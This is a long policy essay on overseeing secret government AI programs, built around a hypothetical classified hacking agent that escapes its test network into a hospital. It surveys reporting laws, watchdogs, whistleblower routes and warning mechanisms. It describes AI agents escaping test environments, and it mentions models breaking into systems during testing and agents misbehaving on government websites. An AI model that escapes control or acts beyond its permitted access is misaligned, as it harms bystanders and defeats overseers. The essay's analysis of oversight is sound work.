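| Rule | Does it apply? | Who must hear | Deadline | Would the hospital or patients learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disputed; a classified contract would probably override it | State emergency office; police or a similar authority if lives are at risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only if an authority passes on a warning |
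| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027, hospital in New York) | Disputed, for similar reasons | State financial services department; police or a similar authority if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only if an authority passes on a warning |
| EU AI Act (hospital in Belgium) | Not to the agent; disputed for the company's model | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to tell them |
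| October 2024 framework | Doubtful that it is still in force | Officials inside the government | None fixed | No |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | No, it leaves out cyber tools | Nobody | None | No |
| Notice of military cyber operations | Probably not, because the escape was unintended | Congressional defense committees | 48 hours | No |
| National Security Act | Probably, if an intelligence agency ran the test | Congressional intelligence committees | None fixed | No |
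| HIPAA | Yes, if the agent breached patient records | Patients | 60 days | Yes, but not who did it |

### A law with no exception for secrets

Most of these exceptions apply without anyone invoking them, so an official who decides that the military's agent falls outside a rule does not have to sign anything or tell anybody. In the Area 51 case, by contrast, the trial judge found that the hazardous waste law had no exception for classified information and that only the president could excuse a federal site from obeying it. MuckRock's *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis* quotes the appeals court's account of that ruling. The EPA therefore needed the exemption that President Clinton signed.

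The exemption lasted a year at a time, and the White House was still renewing it in 2001. According to Steinhardt, the environmental laws also require presidents to report such exemptions to Congress. She could find only two in more than 15 years. One was this exemption, and the other let the government house Cuban and Haitian refugees at a fort in Puerto Rico. Exemptions may have been rare partly because classified reviews already kept the public out.

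A presidential signature is a limited remedy, since the Area 51 workers still did not learn what they had breathed. But the president had to take responsibility for the secrecy in public every year, and anyone could see that the government was withholding something about waste at the site. Under SB 53, by contrast, a contracting officer and a company could create the exception by agreeing to a secrecy clause in a contract the state may never see.

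Congress could model an AI incident law on the waste law, with no standing exception for national security and a one-year exemption that only the president could grant. The main objection is that publishing an exemption could reveal a program whose existence is secret. For those programs, the president could notify the congressional committees in private. The hospital would be no better informed, but somebody outside the agency would know that a report was missing.

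## Who can check a program that the public cannot see?

If a president excused an AI program from reporting an accident and told only the congressional committees, the remedy would depend on what those committees could do. Five other kinds of overseer have clearance: inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a privacy board, agency lawyers, and judges. Several of them were weaker at the end of 2026 than two years earlier.

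### Congressional committees

The intelligence and armed services committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, hold up nominations and cut a program's budget. But the majority party generally controls subpoenas, so when the president's party runs both chambers, minority members, who have the most reason to investigate, can do little more than write letters asking for information.

The president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role, to the "Gang of Eight". These are the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. This arrangement is badly suited to technical programs. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a restricted briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless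 surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and so could not evaluate what he had heard. The public learned of the program from a newspaper more than two years later.

A committee with staff and time can do much more. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee went through more than six million pages before the committee published the 2014 summary of its report on the CIA's torture of prisoners. Most of the full report is still secret.

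A member of Congress can also read a secret aloud on the House or Senate floor. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there, although their chamber can punish them and they may never get another briefing.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general is a watchdog inside an agency who reports to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. Most can demand their agency's records, subpoena documents, question people under oath and hire their own staff. They publish what they can and send the rest to Congress in classified form.

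Agency heads normally cannot stop an inspector general's audit, but some, including the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, can do so on national security grounds. Those who do must explain the decision to Congress, so its committees would at least know about the blocked inquiry.

A more common obstacle is getting the files. The law gives the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a group "direct access" to everything relevant, however secret. But the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) states that the office has no technical means of reaching most records held outside the director's headquarters. It has to ask the agency concerned for them, and the people who retrieve them may work for the person under investigation. The office reported substantive delays in the six months to March 2026.

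President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The White House budget office also withheld money from the council that trains staff for inspectors general and hosts many of their hotlines, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, a page from the ethics watchdog group CREW. Trump has since filled some of the posts with allies. These appointees have pursued alleged fraud in the states instead of scrutinizing their own agencies, according to *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (Broadwater, 2026).

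The offices still do useful work. The intelligence inspector general's findings on how the director's headquarters was adopting AI led Congress to add several AI provisions to the 2026 intelligence law.

### Congress's auditor

The GAO once exposed secret radiation releases, reporting twelve besides the Green Run. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to produce them, but it cannot sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It publishes most of its work.

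In May 2026 GAO's leaders told staff that they had faced "significant access issues" since Trump returned to office, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). Some agencies refused to cooperate because a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, had made the request. Senator John Glenn was a committee chairman when he asked about secret releases in the early 1990s. If he had been in the minority and the Energy Department had refused to cooperate for the same reason, the residents near Dugway might have waited longer to learn of the releases.

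NOTUS describes the military and the spy agencies as notoriously guarded, whoever is president. When GAO studied a senator's hold on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defense leaders it approached would talk to it. GAO's general counsel told NOTUS that the office was still getting what it needed for most of its work. GAO has had only an acting head since December 30, 2025, according to its *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*.

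### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member bipartisan body that reviews counterterrorism programs, can see classified records and publish its conclusions. In January 2014 it reported that the National Security Agency had no adequate legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, had already leaked the program's existence.

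In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one Republican and no quorum (Midpage, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties*). Two of them sued. That May, federal judge Reggie Walton found the firings illegal because they would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). An appeals court suspended his ruling (D.C. Circuit, 2025) and then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, which the president won. In November 2026, James was still urging the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

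Even at full strength, the board would have no role in most secret AI programs, because its mandate is counterterrorism. It could examine a model that put people on a no-fly list, but probably not a hacking agent that escaped into a hospital's computers.

### Lawyers and judges

Agency lawyers often see a program before it starts, when their advice can still prevent harm. They can ask their colleagues almost anything, but they cannot publish the answers, and the officials they advise can overrule or replace them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

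Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes the lawyers' job harder. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book, she argues that power over an operation passes to the engineers who choose a model's data and goals. If a contractor trained the model, the agency's lawyers may not be able to find out whether the government was allowed to use the underlying data.

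Judges have life tenure, so Trump could not dismiss them as he dismissed the inspectors general. A special court approves intelligence surveillance inside the United States and can order the government to change or stop it. Officials must review the court's most significant opinions for release. But the court usually hears only from the government, and Deeks notes that intelligence officials once misdescribed the National Security Agency's surveillance tools to it because they misunderstood how the tools worked. The court also has no authority over most military AI. Other judges see secret evidence only when somebody sues, and few people injured by a secret program reach that stage.

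None of these overseers is an outside body that must approve a secret test in advance, as ACHRE's proposed panel of cleared citizens would have been.

### Two black boxes

Deeks argues more broadly in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI adds a second kind of opacity to official secrecy. Classification already keeps outsiders from seeing how the government makes national security decisions. If officials rely on a model whose reasoning even its programmers cannot follow, they cannot fully explain their own decisions. An overseer with access to classified information who asks why an analyst marked a building as a target may be told, truthfully, that the officials do not know.

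She expects that lawyers will struggle to tell whether a tool obeys the law, and that after an error it will be unclear whether to blame the operator, the agency or the contractor. She also expects that few officials will understand the systems well enough to challenge them, which encourages groupthink. Staff of a national commission on AI found that many officials freely admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts.

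Most of her remedies adapt existing ones. Congress could pass a law regulating high-risk national security AI, modeled on its covert action rules, or at least require regular reports. It could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, which would directly address Rockefeller's problem.

The second black box may well be easier to open than Deeks suggests. A computer system can record every input, output and action, with the time and the version of the model. Officials in older programs recorded what they chose to, and ACHRE had to work out their motives from scattered memos half a century later. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing its past test runs, and nobody could have searched Hanford's history that thoroughly.

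An auditor can also rerun a saved model. In the example of a model biased against applicants from one region, an outsider would need thousands of decisions to notice the bias. An inspector with the model and its logs could change only the region on each application and count how many answers changed, which nobody can do with a visa officer.

Logs can show that an agent entered a hospital's network at 2:14 in the morning, but not necessarily why, because a model's own account of its reasoning may be wrong. But a patient's family first needs to know what happened, and logs can show that even if nobody understands the model. For disclosing harm, then, having the logs matters more than understanding the model. An overseer needs the agency to keep the logs and needs a way to get them without going through the people who ran the program.

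### Whether anyone keeps the records

In October 2026 two senior House members did not know whether the White House was keeping such records. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump after news reports that he had spent hours in the Oval Office the previous December talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

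According to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), two of the most senior members of the committees that oversee the Justice Department and the executive branch also cited two military cases as misuses of AI. In one, an American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed 123 children. In the other, the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified, which they said could easily have started a war with China. On the school, however, they wrote only that "if" the military had acted on a chatbot's faulty advice, Americans had a right to know. Even with their oversight roles, they could not say what part AI had played in the children's deaths.

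Members of the minority asked the White House for a closed briefing by November 11. The topics included the rules for keeping records of officials' chatbot conversations, vendor contracts, any system for catching violations, and past incidents. Because they were in the minority, they could not compel the White House to reply.

Raskin and Garcia argued that the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property, covers these exchanges. The National Archives has said that agency staff should keep AI inputs and outputs they rely on for decisions or official business. But each agency decides which uses meet that standard. An analyst might ask a model about a building, write the target report in her own words, and keep no record of the exchange because she considers it a convenience. After a mistaken strike, even an inspector general with full legal powers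 would find only her report.

### The lawful path for an insider

When an agency tells its overseers nothing, they depend on someone inside the program to report problems. In 1998, Congress created a procedure that lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors lawfully bring it classified concerns. A complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which broadly means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. Disagreements over policy do not count. An incident in which an AI agent escaped a test and killed a patient ought to qualify.

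The employee files the complaint with an inspector general. If it meets the definition, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. A credible complaint goes to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but only after the director explains, through the inspector general, how to do so securely.

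Two officials can block a complaint. The inspector general can end the procedure by deciding that the complaint is not an urgent concern, and the director can fail to forward it or to give the security instructions. The law does not let a court review either decision.

The intelligence inspector general received seven such complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none reached Congress. Three did not meet the definition, two came from people who were not entitled to use the procedure, one was withdrawn, and one was still open. These outcomes do not show that the office suppressed any complaints. One of the rejected complaints, for example, was about a workplace discrimination case.

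### Two complaints, six years apart

The procedure worked in 2019, although the complaint concerned a president's phone call rather than a secret program. On August 12 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department. The Justice Department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, and Maguire did not forward it to Congress.

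Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing its contents. Democrats controlled the House, and its intelligence committee subpoenaed the complaint. The committees received it on September 25, 44 days after the officer filed it, and the public could read a lightly redacted version the next day. The White House's record of the call confirmed the central claim.

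ODNI (2026), a press release from the director's office, now attacks Atkinson for relying on secondhand information and biased witnesses. Some of the officer's information was secondhand, but an inspector general only has to decide whether a complaint appears credible, and the call record soon confirmed the complaint's main claim. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

The second complaint, filed in May 2025, accused the director, Tulsi Gabbard, of restricting circulation of an intelligence report for political reasons. The inspector general's office at the time found that this allegation did not appear credible, according to Newsday (2026). The complainant could still go to the committees, but first needed instructions from Gabbard.

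More than eight months passed before the Gang of Eight saw a heavily redacted copy of the complaint on February 2, 2026. That day, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reported the lawyer's account that Gabbard's office was holding the complaint for a legal review. The office denied wrongdoing. According to a letter published with the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), Gabbard blamed her acting general counsel for never telling her that she had to give the complainant instructions. Three weeks later she still had not provided them. Her office also refused to show the eight leaders the full intelligence report, citing executive privilege, which normally protects a president's conversations with advisers. Senator Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats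 on the two committees, called this unprecedented.

There were reasons for caution. The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, called the report the most sensitive ever submitted with such a complaint and wrote that officials would ordinarily describe it to the eight leaders only orally, according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. The allegation may also have been wrong. But the person accused controlled the complaint's route to Congress, and no rule gave that power to anyone else. Fox had been an aide in Gabbard's office before he became its inspector general, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026).

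Both directors resisted, so that probably doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. In 2019 an inspector general alerted Congress within a month and a committee chairman from the opposing party could issue subpoenas, but neither was true in 2025.

### Reprisal, and the contractor's engineer

The law forbids agencies to punish intelligence employees for lawful disclosures, including by revoking their security clearances. It covers disclosures to cleared recipients, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. It would not protect an engineer who called the hospital, and the engineer could go to prison.

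Officials inside the executive branch enforce the ban on reprisals, and employees generally cannot sue. The intelligence inspector general finished six reprisal investigations in the six months to March 2026 and partly upheld one. Four of the six had been open since 2023. An employee who loses at their own agency can ask the inspector general for a review by an outside panel. The office closed three such requests in that period and was still considering 28.

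Since 2018 the ban has also covered the staff of companies that work for intelligence agencies, but their position is less secure because an agency can withdraw their access to its computers or suggest to the company that it no longer wants them. In one of the six cases, a contractor alleged that two officials had done both, but the investigators did not substantiate the claim.

Whether a contractor's employee can use the urgent-concern procedure also depends on which agency holds the contract. One of the two people turned away in the winter of 2025-26 had accused a defense contractor of using Top Secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries. This person could not use the procedure because their employer did not work for an intelligence agency. The inspector general passed the allegation to the Pentagon and two law enforcement agencies. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's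 hacking operations, is not one of the 18 intelligence agencies. If it had run the test that reached the hospital, an engineer from the AI company might have had no right to use the procedure. The engineer could still have gone to the Pentagon's inspector general or a member of Congress, and a separate law protects defense contractors' staff who report a substantial danger to public safety.

### The AI whistleblower bill

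Employees of AI companies who do not work on government contracts have less protection. Most whistleblower laws cover people who report a violation of law, and many AI risks are not yet illegal. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements also stopped them from voicing their concerns.

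Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who reasonably believe that a system poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. They could report the danger inside the company or to the government, and the company could not force them into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended it to contractors. Congress had passed neither by August. That month, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) described the bill in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* as the strongest proposal so far but said it left gaps.

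The standard in Grassley's bill is much easier to meet than the one in California's SB 53, which protects safety disclosures only when the danger reaches its threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer's warning that a hacking agent could get loose and shut down one hospital's monitors would fall far short of that threshold but could well qualify under Grassley's bill.

The bill would probably help most before a program becomes secret. An engineer who found the flaw in the company's ordinary model could warn the government without risking her job, and the Pentagon might get the warning before adapting the model. Once the work was classified, she would still have to find a cleared official to tell, and protection from being fired would not give her the right to tell the hospital.

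## Can people be warned without giving the secret away?

An engineer who could not lawfully call the hospital would have needed to say very little to help it. The staff needed to know that an intruder was in their network, which machines it could reach and how to cut it off, but not who had built it. Governments have tried several ways of passing on such warnings while keeping the rest secret, with mixed results.

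### Warning someone without naming the source

In 1995 a CIA team in northern Iraq warned an American living there that Iran's Revolutionary Guards meant to kill him because of his missionary work. The team told him they were from the State Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015) repeats this account from Rick Francona, who was on the team.

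Under a July 2015 directive from James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, an intelligence agency must warn an intended victim, or whoever protects them, when it has "credible and specific information" about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to places such as businesses. An agency can deliver the warning anonymously to protect its source, or withhold it if it would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources or operations. No statute seems to require these warnings, so a later director could cancel the directive. A Federation of American Scientists list of directives shows changes to others in 2025 but none to this one.

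Warnings under the directive can be quite precise. On March 7, 2024, the US embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack large gatherings there, including concerts, and American officials also told the Russian government. Vladimir Putin dismissed such Western statements as provocations. On March 22, gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall on the edge of the city. The Associated Press reported that American officials had also warned Iran before bombings that killed 95 people in Kerman that January (Newsday, 2024). So agencies can warn even an adversary without publishing how they know, but the adversary may not believe them. A hospital would be easier to convince, because its technicians could check their own network.

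Outsiders have a much harder time finding out how often agencies stay silent. The directive requires agencies to keep records of the warnings they give. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Committee to Protect Journalists asked four agencies for any records of a duty to warn him. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that such records existed, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, so outsiders cannot use any such records to enforce the duty.

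Agencies also have to share information before anyone can act on it. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the sharing of threat intelligence with Congress and among agencies has slowed and at times stopped. They cite eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter.

The directive would probably not have helped the patients in the hypothetical hospital case, in which a classified Pentagon hacking agent escapes from a test and a patient dies. It covers only intentional harm, and nobody intended to hurt anyone. It also binds only intelligence agencies, and the military unit running the test might not be one. It was unclear whether the directive covered even deliberate cyberattacks, and *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, raised the question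 as soon as the directive became public. A better rule for AI would cover any danger to life from an agency's own system, intentional or not, and would also apply to the military.

### Admitting to a bomb when people are in danger

The Pentagon already has a rule for warning the public about nuclear weapons whose locations it keeps secret. Normally it will "neither confirm nor deny" that the weapons are at a particular place, even when the location is obvious. It says this keeps useful information from enemies, strengthens deterrence and protects the weapons from sabotage and terrorism. But the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) requires the general or admiral in charge at the scene of an accident to confirm that a weapon is there if the public is or may be in danger. The commander does not have to wait for permission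 and tells headquarters as soon as possible afterward.

The rule is weaker abroad, where officials may confirm a weapon's presence if the host government agrees. They must notify public authorities of a danger, but people living nearby might hear only what those authorities choose to pass on.

Officials had more freedom to keep quiet during the Cold War. In 1981 the Pentagon published *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, which covers 32 accidents since 1950. The Air Force had first released most of the summaries in 1977. The introduction explains that officials might or might not have admitted at the time that a weapon was involved, depending on the possibility of public hazard or alarm. Each summary gives the date, the aircraft or missile involved, what burned or exploded, and usually whether radioactive material spread. For most overseas accidents, the location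 is just a phrase such as "Overseas Base".

This information was useful to people living near an accident in the United States. A reader in Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a bomber broke up in January 1961, could learn that two bombs had fallen and that searchers had never recovered part of one, which contained uranium. The Air Force had bought the right to control digging at the site. The summary also reported no detectable radiation.

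The Pentagon's summaries left out a good deal, though. They do not mention how close the Goldsboro bomb came to exploding. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, it went through every arming step except the last. The summary of a 1950 crash in California lists 19 deaths but omits that the plane came down near a trailer camp for 200 service families and that 60 people were hurt. The Center for Defense Information, an outside research group, added those details in its notes when it reprinted the summaries in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). It called the Pentagon's accounts "incomplete, uneven, and vague".

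Whole events were also missing from the public list of accidents. In Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Schlosser described a declassified Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967, many of them trivial. He also found that in January 1961, a hydrogen bomb under a fighter plane was engulfed in flames at Lakenheath, an American base in England. The Pentagon defined the burning of a weapon as an accident, but this one is not on the public list, and the American and British governments both denied that it had happened.

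The longer document was secret, and even some of the people best placed to prevent the next accident had not seen it. Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, first saw it when Schlosser showed it to them.

A similar list for secret AI programs could give the month, the kind of system the agent entered, any injuries, and whether the operators had regained control. It could leave out the model, the unit and the method. It should improve on the nuclear list by having someone outside the agency decide what counts as an incident, and by including near misses. An agent that entered a hospital's computers without hurting anyone would reveal much the same fault as one that killed a patient.

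### Telling the maker about a flaw

Intelligence agencies often find software flaws that the maker does not know about. An agency can use such a flaw to break into an adversary's computers, or it can tell the maker, who will then fix it for everyone, including the adversary. Since the late Obama years, officials from several U.S. departments have weighed these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. If officials decide to keep a flaw secret, they must reconsider after a year, according to The Washington Times (2017).

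A warning can leave out almost all of the secret. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw exploited by a tool stolen from the NSA, reportedly because the agency had warned it. Microsoft's notice did not mention the NSA. The WannaCry attack still disrupted British hospitals two months later, mainly because many organizations had not installed the fix. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for years, and organizations would have had much longer to install a fix if the agency had told Microsoft when it found the flaw.

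The first public figures came out in early 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of these came from earlier years and were released after officials reconsidered them. The government did not know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. The number it kept is secret, so the public cannot tell whether 39 is most of the total or a small part. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that officials can exempt some flaws from review, and that the figures became public only because Senator Ron Wyden released them.

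AI has made this process more important and harder to run, because models now find flaws far faster than people did. In *After the Flood* (2026), Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues that the coming surge in discovered flaws requires changes to how the government keeps flaws for its own operations. The administration's response has focused on repairing flaws. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order had called for (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government had promised too much, though the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

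Few of the proposals made in 2025 and 2026 deal directly with faults in classified AI models, but governments could extend the software process to cover them. If a military test showed that a model got around its operators' controls, the agency would have to tell the company that built it unless officials could show an overriding reason not to. The company could then fix the version it sells to the public without saying where the report came from. The main difficulty is that retraining a model is less certain to work than patching a program, so the company might not be able to fix the fault. It could still warn its other customers or switch off a feature.

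### Publishing how many

A government can let the public know that something is happening by publishing a count of cases, without identifying any of them. The Clinton administration promised yearly figures on secret human research, partly to keep such research rare.

Surveillance offers better evidence of what publishing counts can do. In 2022 the intelligence director's annual statistical report revealed that the FBI had searched a foreign surveillance database for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in a year. The number caused an outcry in Congress, and for 2023 the bureau reported about 57,000 searches. Part of the drop came from changes in how it counted, and the bureau had already begun to tighten its rules. Still, members of Congress could ask why there were so many searches without knowing anything about individual ones.

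For AI, the useful numbers would be how many classified tests gave an agent a route to outside networks, how many agents left the test, and how many people were hurt. When the numbers are small, officials could publish a range, such as "fewer than five", or combine the counts from all agencies. The hospital's patients would learn nothing about themselves from a count, but a reporter who read that one person had died would have a reason to investigate.

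### A panel that must approve the test first

All of these arrangements begin after someone has created a danger. ACHRE proposed a panel of cleared outsiders to review secret releases in advance, but the Clinton administration rejected it, partly because such releases were so rare. That reason does not apply to AI. Anthropic's review of its own testing covered more than 141,000 runs, and an agency developing a hacking agent might well do thousands.

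There are too many runs for a panel to approve each one, but it could approve the conditions under which they happen. For a hacking agent, it might ask how the test network is separated from the internet and who, besides the people running the test, checks this. It could also ask how quickly the operators can stop every copy and where they store the logs. The operators would need a new approval only if they changed any of these conditions.

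The closest working model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. Its members come from outside the Energy Department, and they and their staff can inspect nuclear weapons plants and read classified material. The board's weakness is that it can't order the department to do anything, but it publishes its recommendations where it can, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them. In 1990 the board pressed the department to determine whether chemicals in Hanford's waste tanks could explode.

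Making an AI panel both powerful and independent would be difficult. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of a panel inside the executive branch. A panel that answered to Congress would be safer from the president, but the Constitution does not let Congress give its own officers the power to stop a military test. Either panel would also be vulnerable through its members' clearances, because courts rarely overturn a revocation. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and clearance revocations that teaches intelligence staff to keep silent. The best available design may be an advisory panel that answers to Congress, with a rule that any agency head who rejects its advice must send the congressional committees a signed explanation.

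### Records that open on a date

A panel's decision is of little use later if nobody keeps the records. The Clinton administration agreed that agencies should permanently keep records of review boards' deliberations on secret human research and declassify them "as soon as appropriate". Because that phrase sets no date, officials can postpone declassification indefinitely.

The 1992 law on the Kennedy assassination records required agencies to open every remaining record by October 26, 2017, unless the president certified that the harm from release outweighed the public interest. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed the last group, and most of what remained came out only in March 2025. The deadline was not firm, but it forced each president to decide publicly, and the amount still secret shrank at almost every step.

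Records of an AI test need protection from the first day, because an agency can delete logs in seconds. A law could require the agency to deposit a sealed copy of the logs, the test plan and the model version with the National Archives within a few days of any incident. The facts of an injury, such as the date, the place and what the AI agent did to a patient's equipment, could be opened after perhaps five years, while the methods the agent used to break in could stay sealed for the usual 25.

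### Money set aside beforehand

Congress did not compensate downwinders until 1990, or people near the Trinity test until 2025. Nuclear power accidents were covered much earlier, by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor owners to carry insurance and promised government money above that. When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, insurers opened an office nearby within days and paid living expenses to families who had left home on official advice, without requiring them to prove negligence or illness.

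The Clinton administration declined to design a compensation fund like this for research subjects because there was no finding that many of them were unfairly going without payment. It accepted that spreading the cost of injuries was a reason to consider one. It also pointed out that the threat of lawsuits makes researchers careful. In a classified program, government immunity and secrecy remove most of that threat, so the argument for a fund is stronger.

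A fund for people harmed by secret AI could reveal who caused an injury by paying for it. Congress could avoid this by covering any hospital patient injured by a serious computer intrusion, whoever was behind it. Families hurt by the government's AI agent would apply alongside families hurt by criminals, and the fund would presume the cause from the time and place of the injury, so that no family had to prove it. The Treasury could then charge the responsible agency privately. Families would still not learn what had happened, and the fund would cost much more than one for government accidents alone. Hospitals might also spend less on security if they expected someone else to pay.

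### The security objections

Katsas (2021) makes the most careful case for official silence in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency*, the ruling on the Khashoggi records. Several of the argument's premises apply to AI.

A warning can reveal a capability. If an agency admitted that it had known of a threat to Khashoggi, anyone who had discussed the plot on a particular channel would learn that Americans were listening to it. If it admitted that it had known nothing, adversaries would learn of a blind spot. The agency also could not answer only when the answer was harmless, because its refusals would soon reveal the other cases.

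This argument is good for intercepted messages but much weaker for an accident with the government's own AI agent. There is no informant or wiretap to protect, and the hospital's logs already contain traces of what the agent did. The main secret left is who owns the agent, which a warning can leave out. Refusals also need not reveal anything if one office sends every warning. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already tells organizations when it learns that criminals or foreign spies are in their networks. A call about the military's agent would sound like any other, though a careful adversary might still suspect something if the government knew about an intrusion within minutes.

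Small facts can also be combined to expose a secret, and the court accepted that even a suspicion of surveillance could lead targets to change their methods. The nuclear accident summaries offer some support for the worry about combining facts, since the Center for Defense Information identified one of the Pentagon's unnamed overseas bases as Lakenheath the same year. AI tools would make such identifications faster. The best response is to give different people different facts. A hospital needs details about its own network, which reveal little about other tests, while the public needs only totals and short summaries that someone has checked against everything already published. If a program is so secret that even a count of one would expose it, a private notice to the hospital is probably the most that officials could safely allow.

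Every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, but a panel of seven overseers would add very little to a program that already employs hundreds. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who were responsible for some of the largest known American leaks of this century, all had access through their own jobs in the military or with a contractor, not as outside overseers. Senator Rockefeller, who was an overseer, kept his objections to the NSA's surveillance private until a newspaper had exposed the program. A lack of oversight can also raise the risk, because an insider with no lawful way to reach an effective overseer has more reason to go to a reporter.

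The last objection is that review takes time, and a government racing a rival may have none to spare. This is the hardest objection to answer, because nobody can say in advance how much harm a two-week delay would do. A panel could review the test while engineers set it up, under a fixed deadline, and a commander could go ahead in a real emergency and explain afterward. The government has asked AI companies to give it up to 30 days with a model before release, so it seems to accept some delay in order to learn about a model. An escape can also cause a delay. OpenAI paused training its latest models after its agents misbehaved on government websites.

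### What the hospital's patients would have heard

The table shows how each arrangement would work in the hospital case, first in its current form and then in the form suggested here. The times assume that the operators notice the escape within an hour.

| Arrangement | What patients would learn now | What they would learn if officials adapted it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn | Nothing, because the harm was accidental | The hospital hears that an intruder is inside and how to cut it off | Hours |
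| Nuclear accident rule | Nothing, because it covers only nuclear and radioactive material | The hospital also hears that the intruder is the government's | Hours |
| Software-flaw process | Nothing, though the hospital might get a fix for a flaw the agent used | The company also learns of the model's fault | Weeks or months |
| Advance fund | No such fund exists | The family receives money without an explanation | Months |
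| Public accident summaries | Nothing | An agent under test entered an unnamed hospital and a patient died | Up to a year |
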